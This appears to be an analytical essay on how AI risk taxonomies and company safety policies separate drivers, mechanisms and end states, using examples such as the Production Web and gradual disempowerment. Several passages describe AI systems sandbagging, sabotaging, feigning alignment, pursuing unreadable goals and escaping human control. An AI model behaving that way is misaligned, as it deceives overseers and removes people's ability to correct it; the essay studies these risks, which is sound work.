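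Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has four thresholds in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes the EU Code's four risks and those on which the companies in the Frontier Model Forum have reached a consensus.

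| Document or body | Entries |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical abilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| EU Code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
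| Frontier Model Forum | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; advanced autonomous behaviour |

None of these entries is a driver. Most are mechanisms, usually abilities that somebody could misuse or that could help an AI system escape control. Loss of control could be an end state if it is permanent. Neither competition nor enfeeblement has its own entry.

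Human dependence is part of one of Anthropic's thresholds, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, making a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Reliance matters here because it gives a misaligned system opportunities, so the threshold would not cover a ministry whose staff had forgotten how to work without a perfectly obedient AI system.

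Automated research is a mechanism that could speed up the others. Anthropic's threshold covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons. For now, the company tests only for automated AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". The threshold is crossed if AI systems replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and is likely to accelerate further.

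OpenAI separates the dangers it tracks from those it is still studying. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, among the Research Categories, which do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, for instance by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

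Tracking can have consequences soon after a result arrives. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities. It had come to that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal evaluations. These policies have no comparable test for whether a race has become too intense.

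A threshold for slow dangers would be difficult to write. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a path in which generally capable AI systems displace human workers until people lose their autonomy. This path starts with an ability that almost everybody wants, so there is little reason to block it early, and most of the useful measures concern how society adopts AI. When a race makes war between states more likely, almost any incident might be the trigger. Measures against such a race are mainly diplomatic.

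### Slowing the race itself

Competition affects company policies even though they set no threshold for it. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

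Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused for safety while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. The company says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. In the invented chain, a pause by one competitor could leave the chance of a race at 0.8. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which gives outsiders a reason to check it.

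Its policy also contains promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay if necessary.
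- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions hold. OpenAI also says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under both policies, a driver can weaken the protection against every mechanism that has a threshold. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that competition and governance failure could weaken developers and governments at once, the two groups to which the experts gave most responsibility for AI risks.

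Other proposals in 2026 aimed to change the race itself. In July, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for slowing it, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did the same in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". People can evidently treat competition as a high-priority problem without having a threshold for it. Coordination suits the problem better than a threshold in one company's policy because it could lower the chance of a race for everyone, but it only works if enough competitors take part and can check that the others do.

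### Other explanations for the thresholds

Company thresholds don't cover drivers or slow end states, but nothing in these documents shows that the taxonomies are responsible. The 2023 overview already listed the AI race as one of its four main categories, so if prominence on a list were enough to make companies set a threshold, they would probably have one for competition.

Measurability is a more direct explanation. According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A company can test whether a model helps people make a weapon, but it has no similar test for enfeeblement. A slow failure might also not count as immediate, although it could still qualify as irreversible.

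But companies also keep thresholds that are hard to measure. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of the AI research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its more advanced models in response. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July, it still described the threshold as difficult to define in practice. Measurability therefore helps explain which thresholds companies choose, but it can't be a strict requirement at every company.

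Legal duties may also influence companies' priorities. Companies that have to report on particular risks have a reason to organise their work around them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU Code. However, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their safety policies in 2023, before either set of rules existed, so legal duties can't be why they began with dangerous abilities. Those policies may have helped shape the rules.

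The simplest explanation may be that companies focus on what they can control. A company can withhold a model that is too good at designing weapons, but it can't end a race by itself or decide how much a society delegates to machines, so it makes sense for its thresholds to concentrate on things it can test and stop. A government that copied those thresholds as its own priorities would neglect risks it has more power to address, since it can regulate all the competitors in its territory and negotiate with other states.

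## Following a slow failure across the categories

A slow failure is hard to find in a list of risks because it has no decisive event, so the reader has to look up its steps one at a time. The Production Web, a story by Critch and Russell, is a good example because its steps are clear and most of them also appear in the other taxonomies.

### The Production Web

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Rival technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. One company then makes a version that can do software engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more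 cheaply than people can.

The more a company automates, the faster it can deliver goods and close deals. Some companies keep their human workers out of principle but can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company has either automated completely or closed. Meanwhile life improves in most countries, because products are cheaper and most people who lose their jobs receive generous payments.

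Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight then start trading with one another. A new kind of manufacturer joins them, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, electricity and somewhere to work. Together these companies can supply everything they need, so they no longer have to buy anything from the rest of the world, although they still sell it cheap goods.

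Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, goals its software learned by imitating human executives. These goals exist only as large networks of parameters that nobody can read. Officials in cautious countries try to find out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, but they find few records that a person could follow. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

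By the time people agree that the objectives are wrong, the companies' facilities are everywhere, well protected and necessary for basic needs. The companies no longer have a reason to please anyone, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. At best, people organise a shutdown and live through decades of economic disruption and possibly famine; at worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

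Critch and Russell give four reasons for the outcome. The technology spread while it was useful. Competition then led companies to hand over control, both by automating their own work and by choosing equally fast trading partners. People couldn't agree on when to slow down. And once the companies could supply one another, neither production nor sales gave them a reason to protect human well-being.

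A normal company that poisons its workers and customers will run out of both, but a company in the web needs neither. Critch and Russell compare this to an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes produces toxins as a side effect. The algae don't need swimmers, so harming swimmers doesn't stop the bloom.

They also point to colonies that became independent enough to revolt, and to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. The story is fiction, and although these comparisons make it plausible that an industry could escape control, they aren't evidence that a fully automated one would.

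### Finding the steps in other lists

The table divides the story into eight steps and lists each step's causal role and most likely place in the other taxonomies. The placements are judgements based on how each work describes its entries.

| Step | Causal role | 2022 hazards | 2023 overview | MIT subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management software spreads | Mechanism | Enfeeblement, in part | AI race | Loss of human agency |
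| Automated companies outcompete the rest | Driver | None | AI race | Competitive dynamics |
| They trade mainly with one another | Mechanism | None | AI race | Multi-agent risks |
| They pursue objectives copied from executives | Mechanism | Proxy misspecification | Rogue AIs | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Audits fail | Mechanism | None | AI race, in part | Governance failure |
| People depend on the companies | Mechanism | Enfeeblement | AI race | Loss of human agency |
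| Vital resources run down | Mechanism | None | None | Environmental harm |
| Humanity dies out | End state | None | None | None |

Competition is the driver, although the closure of a particular company is an event. Governance failure is a driver when it means a lasting lack of oversight, but here the authorities try to audit the companies and fail, so the failed audits are a mechanism. The loss of farmland and water passes the harm test on its own, but it is still a mechanism on this path because people could recover if they shut the companies down in time.

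Critch and Russell classify the whole story as one type, diffusion of responsibility. Several rival companies built the management software, so no unified group is accountable for it, and the decision tree ends at its first question. The answer is the same at every step because the creators don't change. Any taxonomy that classifies a whole case by one question, rather than classifying each of its steps, will put a slow failure in a single category.

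This is a problem for anyone who reads only the names of the types. The name "diffusion of responsibility" doesn't refer to competition or dependence. The type also includes the flash crash of 2010, which took only minutes, so it doesn't separate slow failures from fast ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar slide into enfeeblement in their chapter on the AI race, but with a different ending. Natural selection among AI systems favours selfish traits, and the systems' advantages over people could eventually allow them to displace humanity. This outcome doesn't require a closed loop of trade or a shortage of water.

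The 2023 overview covers another part of the Production Web in its chapter on rogue AIs, where Hendrycks and colleagues describe proxy gaming (pursuing a flawed objective) and goal drift (an AI system's goals changing as it adapts to its surroundings). A company that keeps expanding its market share after this no longer benefits anyone would be an example of proxy gaming. The overview therefore explains in separate chapters why the companies are in charge and why they do harm.

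The eight hazards from 2022 cover less of the story, and five of its eight steps match none of them. Enfeeblement and proxy misspecification describe parts of the story, and deception might apply if the companies keep people content while pursuing something else.

The MIT database covers every step except extinction, but spreads the seven steps over six subdomains in three domains. Some of the matches are loose. Slattery and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race between AI developers or states, whereas most of the competitors in the Production Web are ordinary companies that use AI. The database's examples of environmental harm are the energy and materials that computing requires. The audits fail because nobody can follow the records, so they could equally go under lack of transparency.

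### Where the database puts these works

Slattery and colleagues also publish a table of the subdomains in which they placed each work's risks. It shows how they classified the same material in practice.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy is listed in the database under four subdomains: weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of robustness. It is not listed under loss of human agency or multi-agent risks, although the Production Web story is almost entirely about those two. The database collects the categories in each work, so the story is included only as part of its category, diffusion of responsibility, which was probably placed under governance failure. The longer descriptions of the other three subdomains cite the paper for risks that belong to its other types: terrorism, side effects such as pollution, and lab leaks and addictive products.

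Something similar happened to enfeeblement. Slattery and colleagues recorded the 2022 guide, which has an entry for enfeeblement, under loss of human agency. They placed the 2023 overview, which has no such entry, under six other subdomains.

A search of the database for loss of human agency will therefore find the 2022 list but miss two works that describe the danger at greater length. This is because the database follows the sensible rule of copying risks as their authors presented them. A pathway recorded whole under another name may not appear when people search for one of its steps.

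### The path and its weight

When a list splits one path across several entries, raters may divide its probability among them and never add the figures back together, so the path's total probability is lost. Whether readers still recognize the path depends on what they already know.

Someone who has read the Production Web story can find seven of its eight steps in the MIT database and put them in order. Those steps are spread across six of the database's 24 subdomains, and without a story or arrows between subdomains, a reader has little reason to connect competition between companies with a shortage of drinking water.

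The short definitions provide some of the links but leave out the most important one in the story, between competition and delegation. Slattery and colleagues include it in the supplement, where they write that organisations may hand control to AI systems in order to stay competitive, and cite the 2022 guide. A reader who uses only the table of subdomains won't see this link.

A slow failure is also hard to follow because its individual steps can be harmless. A person who checks each step of the Production Web for harm will at first find higher profits, cheaper goods and early retirement. Trade between automated companies looks like any other trade. It becomes dangerous when combined with objectives nobody can read and a population that can't do without the companies, so the danger doesn't belong to any single entry in a taxonomy.

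Critch and Russell make a related point about lead in food. The amount in a single meal may be too small for anyone to notice, but lead can slowly accumulate and cause mental health problems, and enough of these could weaken the institutions that depend on healthy people. Regulators therefore test food and require shops to keep legible records rather than waiting for diners to complain. To deal with a slow failure in the economy, somebody would similarly have to measure the total, for instance the share of essential goods that people could still produce without automated companies.

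When a list scatters the stages of a slow failure, readers who already know the pathway therefore miss only its weight, but those who learn the subject from the list may miss the pathway too. This argument rests on how the lists look. Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of a scattered list are worse at thinking of slow failures than readers of a whole story.

### How many frameworks mention the steps

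The proportion of frameworks that mention each step is the closest thing to a measurement of its visibility. These figures come from the March 2026 edition of the repository, which covers 74 documents.

| Entry | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
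| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse (whole domain) | 73% | 16% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations (whole domain) | 78% | 26% |

The 21% for competition covers a single subdomain, while the 73% for misuse and the 78% for system failures cover whole domains. A document counts towards a domain if it mentions any of that domain's subdomains, so comparing these figures favours the domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm, the domain that includes competition and governance failure, reaches 77%.

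Comparing subdomains is fairer, and it still shows a gap. Weapons and lack of robustness each appear in more than half of the documents, while competition appears in about a fifth, up from 12% in the 2024 edition. Loss of human agency appears in 34%, more than lack of transparency (30%) or dangerous capabilities (26%), so it isn't unusually neglected.

A reader who consults a single framework is unlikely to find several steps of a slow failure together. According to the table of subdomains, only five of the 74 frameworks cover competitive dynamics, governance failure and loss of human agency. The number is small mostly because a typical framework covers little of the subject, and authors don't seem to avoid the combination. The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and if each of the 74 had picked eight at random, about two would have included all three.

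These counts may also understate how much attention the field pays to slow failures. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that covered only one category of risk and those that discussed sources of risk very abstractly. This made sense for a database of broad classifications, but an essay devoted to one slow failure would normally not qualify.

A framework's subject also affects whether it includes competition. Thirteen of the documents are about large language models, and somebody classifying a chatbot's faults has little reason to include a race between states. Most importantly, the figure for competition may be low because some authors overlooked it or because others treated it as a cause and therefore left it off a list of harms. If every author separated drivers from end states perfectly, the figure for competition in lists of end states would be zero.

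Slattery and colleagues usually had a single reviewer code each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. Even with perfect coding, the percentages couldn't show whether listing drivers, mechanisms and end states together made slow failures harder to see.

### Starting from the pathway

Some researchers avoid the problem by describing the whole path first. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

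Her example of the decisive kind is the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills everyone because people could switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use. This path has few steps, and all depend on one system. On an accumulative path, the trigger may be modest. A society in good condition would survive it, so the trigger explains little about the collapse without the years of damage before it.

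Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads to whatever depends on that model. It may then grow because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effects return to their source and start again. Eventually the system may cross a threshold and change suddenly, like glass that breaks under increasing pressure.

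These effects can spread between the economy, politics and the military. In one of her loops, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round weakens democratic institutions, which makes it harder for the country to deal with an economic crisis or avoid a war.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people can't tell fabricated evidence from real evidence. Cyberattacks have become more sophisticated, and billions of people lose their electricity. Markets crash, and distrust hinders efforts to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises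 to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Most lists would count each harm in MISTER as a separate social risk, well below the level of an existential one. Here they are mechanisms that lead to a worse end state, and some, such as lasting distrust, become drivers of later steps. Kasirzadeh notes that people use "risk" to mean an unwanted event, its cause, its probability or its expected harm. This may be partly why mixed lists look natural. "Unemployment is a risk" and "competition is a risk" are both normal English, but the first usually names a harm and the second a cause.

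The two hypotheses may be closer than the contrast suggests. Kasirzadeh counts Ord among those who see catastrophe as a single decisive event, but Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which a gradual process can also reach. In the Production Web, that point comes when people can no longer live without the companies or stop them, which happens before the water runs out.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that past civilisations were far less connected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic supports her claim that damage spreads quickly, but it gives less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted started working again.

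Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because AI will interact with complicated institutions, which the paperclip example ignores. That is a good reason to study such paths, but it doesn't make them easier to test. She recommends computer simulations, which could at least show how strong the feedback between, say, unemployment and distrust would have to be to stop a society from recovering.

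Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely to happen, even as it makes the scenario easier to imagine. If a scenario needs eight things to happen, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance. At 50% each, the chance is about 0.4%.

The best reply is that the accumulative hypothesis doesn't depend on one story. Manipulation might matter less than it does in MISTER and unemployment might matter more, or the trigger might be a drought. Collapse by some such path can be much more likely than collapse by any particular one. But a hypothesis that allows so many paths is also harder to refute, and Kasirzadeh says only that she sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one.

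The individual steps in a story are easier to test than the whole story. For the Production Web, economists could measure whether highly automated companies prefer to trade with one another, and whether companies that keep people in charge lose market share. Auditors could check how often they can reconstruct an automated decision. If highly automated companies turned out not to prefer trading with one another, the story would lose one of its main steps and be less plausible.

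Looking for links also suggests different remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of superintelligence research, perhaps through a treaty like the one on nuclear non-proliferation, but she recommends a network of local and regional bodies to watch for accumulating harm. She also suggests limiting how much infrastructure connects to a superintelligent system. By the same reasoning, a government worried about a Production Web might keep some food and water supplies independent of automated companies, so that people could shut the companies down and still have food and water.

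An Oxford repository of threat models, which are descriptions of how a danger could lead to harm, includes one called polycrisis, in which several interacting harms together cause or constitute a catastrophe. Harms that cause the catastrophe are mechanisms that lead to something worse, while harms that constitute it are, in combination, the end state. For example, a country might be able to bear unemployment, distrust or failing public services alone, but no longer function with all three. A list that rates each harm separately leaves out this combined end state.

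The idea's weakness is that almost any bad decade contains several harms at once. To make the claim specific, an analyst has to say how the harms interact. For example, unemployment might make people easier to manipulate, and manipulation might turn voters against policies that would help the unemployed. If each harm would have been just as bad without the others, they only happened at the same time.

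Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, divide a slow failure by the parts of society in which it takes place, covering the economy, culture and the state in turn. For each, they describe how the system's need for people helps keep it serving human interests, and how AI could remove that need. Competition can then appear within each part as a reason for the change, and loss of human influence as its result, so neither has to be listed as a separate risk. The main objection is that this arrangement could again make one failure look like three. Kulveit and colleagues address this in a further section on how the three systems reinforce one another, for instance when economic power shapes culture and political decisions.

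## Arranging risks so that causes and outcomes stay apart

Some ways of arranging AI risks mix causes with outcomes less than others. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried four alternatives to a single list. Some wrote separate lists of causes and harms. Others gave factors that affect many risks their own section, described whole pathways, or split each entry into separate fields.

The designs are easiest to compare when applied to the same danger. In a simple version of enfeeblement, competition and convenience lead organisations to delegate work to AI systems. Staff then lose skills and check less of what the systems do, which leads to more delegation. In the end people can't manage without the systems and can't relearn what they have forgotten.

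### Two linked lists

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write safety standards for general-purpose AI. In an appendix, Gipiškis and colleagues criticise Slattery and colleagues' pair of taxonomies as "not cleanly separated by cause and effect". For example, they regard the domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations as a cause, although other domains in the same taxonomy are harms.

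One proposal has separate taxonomies for harms and for sources of risk. It defines a harm as an event or social development that damages people, property or the environment, and a risk source as anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or together with other things. Sources therefore come earlier on a causal path than the harms they lead to.

The taxonomy of harms starts by separating damage that an AI system does through its outputs and actions from side effects, such as pollution from making and running the hardware. The taxonomy of sources asks five questions:

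- Did somebody act on purpose?
- Did the risk come from a person, an AI system or both?
- Did one part fail, or did several parts interact badly?
- Was the system too capable or not capable enough?
- Did the risk arise before or after deployment?

The question about interaction is the most useful one for slow failures. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of recommendation algorithms, which may have polarised society even though each worked as intended, showing people content they were likely to engage with. Looking for a broken component would not reveal the problem.

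The two taxonomies still have gaps. Autonomous weapons and deception are listed as harms, though both are closer to mechanisms. Human dependence on AI is missing. Competition is mentioned only in passing, as a cause of some of the side effects, and none of the five questions covers why somebody took a risk.

Uuk and colleagues based the two lists in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) on the academic literature. They searched three databases, found 1,781 documents and kept 86 after screening. From these they derived 13 systemic risks, meaning large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, and 50 sources of such risks. Several subjects appear in both lists.

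| Subject | Among the 13 risks | Among the 50 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Security, which includes arms races | Dangerous development races; geopolitical competition; winner-take-all dynamics |
| Weak governance | Governance | Rapid development outpacing regulation; resistance to international law |
| Misaligned AI | Control | AI objectives misaligned with human intentions |
| Dependence on AI | Irreversible change, in part | Automation bias; overreliance in critical sectors |

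Governance failure is the clearest case of a driver listed as a risk. Uuk and colleagues define it as the failure of regulation and oversight because AI is complex and changes quickly. Like a race, it does no harm by itself. They defend the lists by saying they only describe how academics write about systemic risk and don't judge whether those academics are right. An accurate record of a literature that mixes causes with outcomes will probably mix them too. They also call the lists a first version, made after a rapid review of the papers.

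Two lists can't fully separate drivers, mechanisms and end states. Even if every harm were in the right place, the list of sources would still mix drivers with mechanisms. Uuk and colleagues, for instance, list development races at the same level as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals until after its release.

Neither pair of lists has a full set of links. A reader of Uuk and colleagues learns that development races contribute to systemic risk, but has to guess which of the 13 risks they affect most. Filling in all the links would mean judging 13 × 50, or 650, pairs. With links, the enfeeblement pathway would look like this:

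| Source | Harms it contributes to |
|---|---|
| Competition | Irreversible dependence; war; accidents |
| Convenience | Irreversible dependence |
| Delegation to AI systems | Irreversible dependence; unemployment |
| Loss of skills and checks | Irreversible dependence; undetected errors |

The table clearly shows that competition matters to several harms, but not the order of the steps. It doesn't show that competition works through delegation, or that the loss of skills leads to more delegation.

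### Sources and risks in European rules

Uuk and colleagues based their distinction between risks and sources on a recital of the European Union's AI Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law. The recital gives examples of systemic risks and of conditions that influence them. Uuk and colleagues classed examples such as major accidents and threats to democratic processes as risks, and examples such as a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the way its developer releases it as sources.

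Separating sources from risks took some judgement. The recital describes models that copy themselves as a risk, whereas Uuk and colleagues classed self-replication as a source. That fits the harm test better, because a model may copy itself without damaging anything. All the sources they took from the recital concern a model, its use or its release. Competition isn't one of them, although the recital allows for "other factors".

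The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar starting point. As quoted in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, it defines risk modelling as specifying "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Such a pathway begins with the model, so it would not include a race that hurried the model's release. This limit is sensible for rules aimed at developers, who can change a model more easily than they can change the market.

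The code also names characteristics that help to decide which risks count as systemic, including high velocity, effects that compound or cascade, and damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse. Enfeeblement could develop slowly and still have the other two characteristics.

### Factors set apart from risks

One way to apply the branching test is to give a cause that contributes to many risks its own section, separate from those risks. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market, then adds a section on "cross-cutting risk factors". techUK, a British trade association, says in its summary, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, that these factors don't fit neatly into the three categories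 because each contributes to many risks.

Grey and Segerie (2025) did much the same in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. Their main categories are misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals) and systemic risks, which arise as AI becomes part of society. A later section covers five "risk amplifiers": race dynamics, accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability.

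Their account of races shows the advantage of this design. Racing makes misuse more likely because powerful abilities can reach malicious people before anyone has developed defences. It also leaves less time for alignment research and pushes AI into critical infrastructure before society can adapt. In a mixed list, an author would have to explain this three times or leave most of it out.

Grey and Segerie can also discuss what makes races dangerous. Drug companies also compete intensely, but they rarely cut safety testing to get ahead, because regulators can reject a drug and patients can sue. Such a comparison suggests remedies for the driver, such as approval rules and liability, which could reduce several risks at once.

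The amplifiers do not all have the same causal role, though. Race dynamics are a driver, while an accident is a mechanism, a specific event that a race could make more likely. Grey and Segerie describe one from the training of the language model GPT-2, when its developers mistakenly reversed a sign in the code that rewarded good answers. While they slept, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could.

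The drivers among the amplifiers are also hard to tell apart. Grey and Segerie use the Ford Pinto as an example of indifference, because Ford knew the petrol tank was dangerous and sold the car anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same car as an example of competition. Both can be right, since competition may have made indifference profitable. But an analyst counting cases under each heading would get different totals depending on whose list she used.

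*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists enfeeblement as a systemic risk, in a group called "accumulative" with mass unemployment, the concentration of power, value lock-in and the erosion of shared knowledge. Grey and Segerie describe how people who delegate mental work lose the ability to notice bad advice and then depend on AI even more. They compare this to satellite navigation, which has weakened people's sense of direction. They add that competition pushes organisations to automate decisions, which leaves people without the human officials who might have taken their side.

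Here is the enfeeblement pathway with its factors set apart:

- **Risk:** enfeeblement, in which people delegate work, lose skills and become irreversibly dependent.
- **Factor that raises this and other risks:** competition.

Convenience isn't listed as a cross-cutting factor because it does little to make risks such as a biological attack more likely. It may matter as much as competition does for enfeeblement, but it appears only in the description of that risk. The design favours drivers with many effects over those with one large effect. It also doesn't separate causes from outcomes among the remaining entries. Grey and Segerie say, for example, that the concentration of power can lead to value lock-in, though both are in the same group.

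### Pathway models

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin, a co-author of Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue, aims to show, step by step, how AI could cause a catastrophe. He describes six risks, each with a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model that can help design a pathogen, the event is the pathogen's release and the consequence is mass death.

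Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, which help identify measures that work for similar risks. The table shows how he describes gradual loss of control, his closest equivalent to enfeeblement.

| Dimension | What it asks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to cause harm? | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something unwanted or fail at something wanted? | Variable in the main discussion, succeeds in the summary |
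| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause it? | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several? | Several |
| Linearity | Is the path a simple chain? | No |
| Reach | Does the harm spread beyond those involved? | No |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect or an effect of an effect? | Variable in the main discussion, direct in the summary |

Two of the answers differ between the main discussion and the summary, which suggests that even one person can find these judgements difficult. For order, "variable" seems to fit Chin's definition better. His example of an indirect effect is political instability that follows mass unemployment, and the loss of autonomy in this pathway also follows from people losing their jobs.

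The pathway starts with AI systems that are good at many tasks. People adopt them widely because they are useful, and the systems then displace people from paid work. Those people can no longer afford what they need to survive. In Chin's terms, general capability is the hazard, displacement is the event and the loss of human autonomy is the consequence. One of his remedies is to make sure people's basic needs are met.

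This danger differs from enfeeblement. A government could prevent the poverty in Chin's scenario by paying everybody a generous income, yet people might still forget how to run a power station. The two pathways share a beginning and part of their ending, but they need different remedies. Chin acknowledges that each of his pathways shows only one scenario and that others may be plausible.

Chin's three-part format is also better suited to sudden dangers than to gradual ones. Displacement of workers could take decades, and calling it an event hides this. Chin notices the same difficulty with environmental harm, which he says no single event triggers. He chooses the flash crash of 2010 as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control. The crash took minutes, but he points out that the move to automated trading had taken years.

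Only one of Chin's six pathways includes competition, the one that leads to war between states. A race could also speed up the displacement of workers, but the pathway for gradual loss of control begins with the AI systems, so someone who read only that pathway would miss competition as a driver. Chin does say that real risks are more interconnected than they appear in his separate diagrams, and gives the example of an AI race that results in an authoritarian regime using AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

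Anyone who wants to include feedback loops needs a diagram that can show them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is the fishbone diagram, in which people write an unwanted event at the "head" of a fish and repeatedly ask why it might happen. The answers become bones that branch off the spine. The method is quick and simple, but each bone leads only towards the head, so the diagram can't show feedback. Koessler and Schuett consider it unsuitable for competitive dynamics for this reason.

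They recommend causal maps for such problems. A group lists the relevant events, puts similar ones together and draws arrows from causes to effects. It then looks for loops and for events where many arrows meet. The enfeeblement pathway needs only two lines:

Competition and convenience → delegation → loss of skills and checks → irreversible dependence

Loss of skills and checks → more delegation

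The causal map is the only layout so far that shows every step in order, both drivers and the loop. It doesn't show how strong the loop is, and causal maps normally don't include likelihoods. A large map can also become unreadable. With 24 entries there are 552 possible arrows, because each entry could affect the other 23.

### Separate fields in one entry

Medical reference works list a rash as a symptom of measles, not as a separate disease. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) use this comparison in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* to explain their design, which separates a risk from the ways it appears. They work for Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, and are describing its product.

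One paper criticizes most taxonomies for confusing harms with mechanisms and causes. In its example, "discriminatory outcomes" are a harm, "dataset bias" is a mechanism and a lack of diversity in the development team is a root cause. The paper says the MIT repository puts all three at the same level, but it accepts this as a trade-off of collecting so many sources. An auditor can't work from such a list, because she needs to know what to measure, where to look for it and what to recommend.

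Each Eticas entry therefore names one risk and has a field for its mechanisms. The benefit is clearest in the example of a privacy leak, where a model can reveal personal data that a user gave it earlier or that it memorised in training. The auditors test the two separately. Leaks of user-provided data reach the highest severity level when they occur in 60% of trials, while leaks of memorised data reach it at 30%, because the person concerned may not know that the model has the information.

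Galdon Clavell and colleagues apply the first standard to published results for an early version of GPT-4. When given no examples of disclosure, the model never disclosed the email addresses it had received. It disclosed them in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. If the auditors had pooled everything under "privacy", they could have missed how easily a few examples led the model to disclose the addresses.

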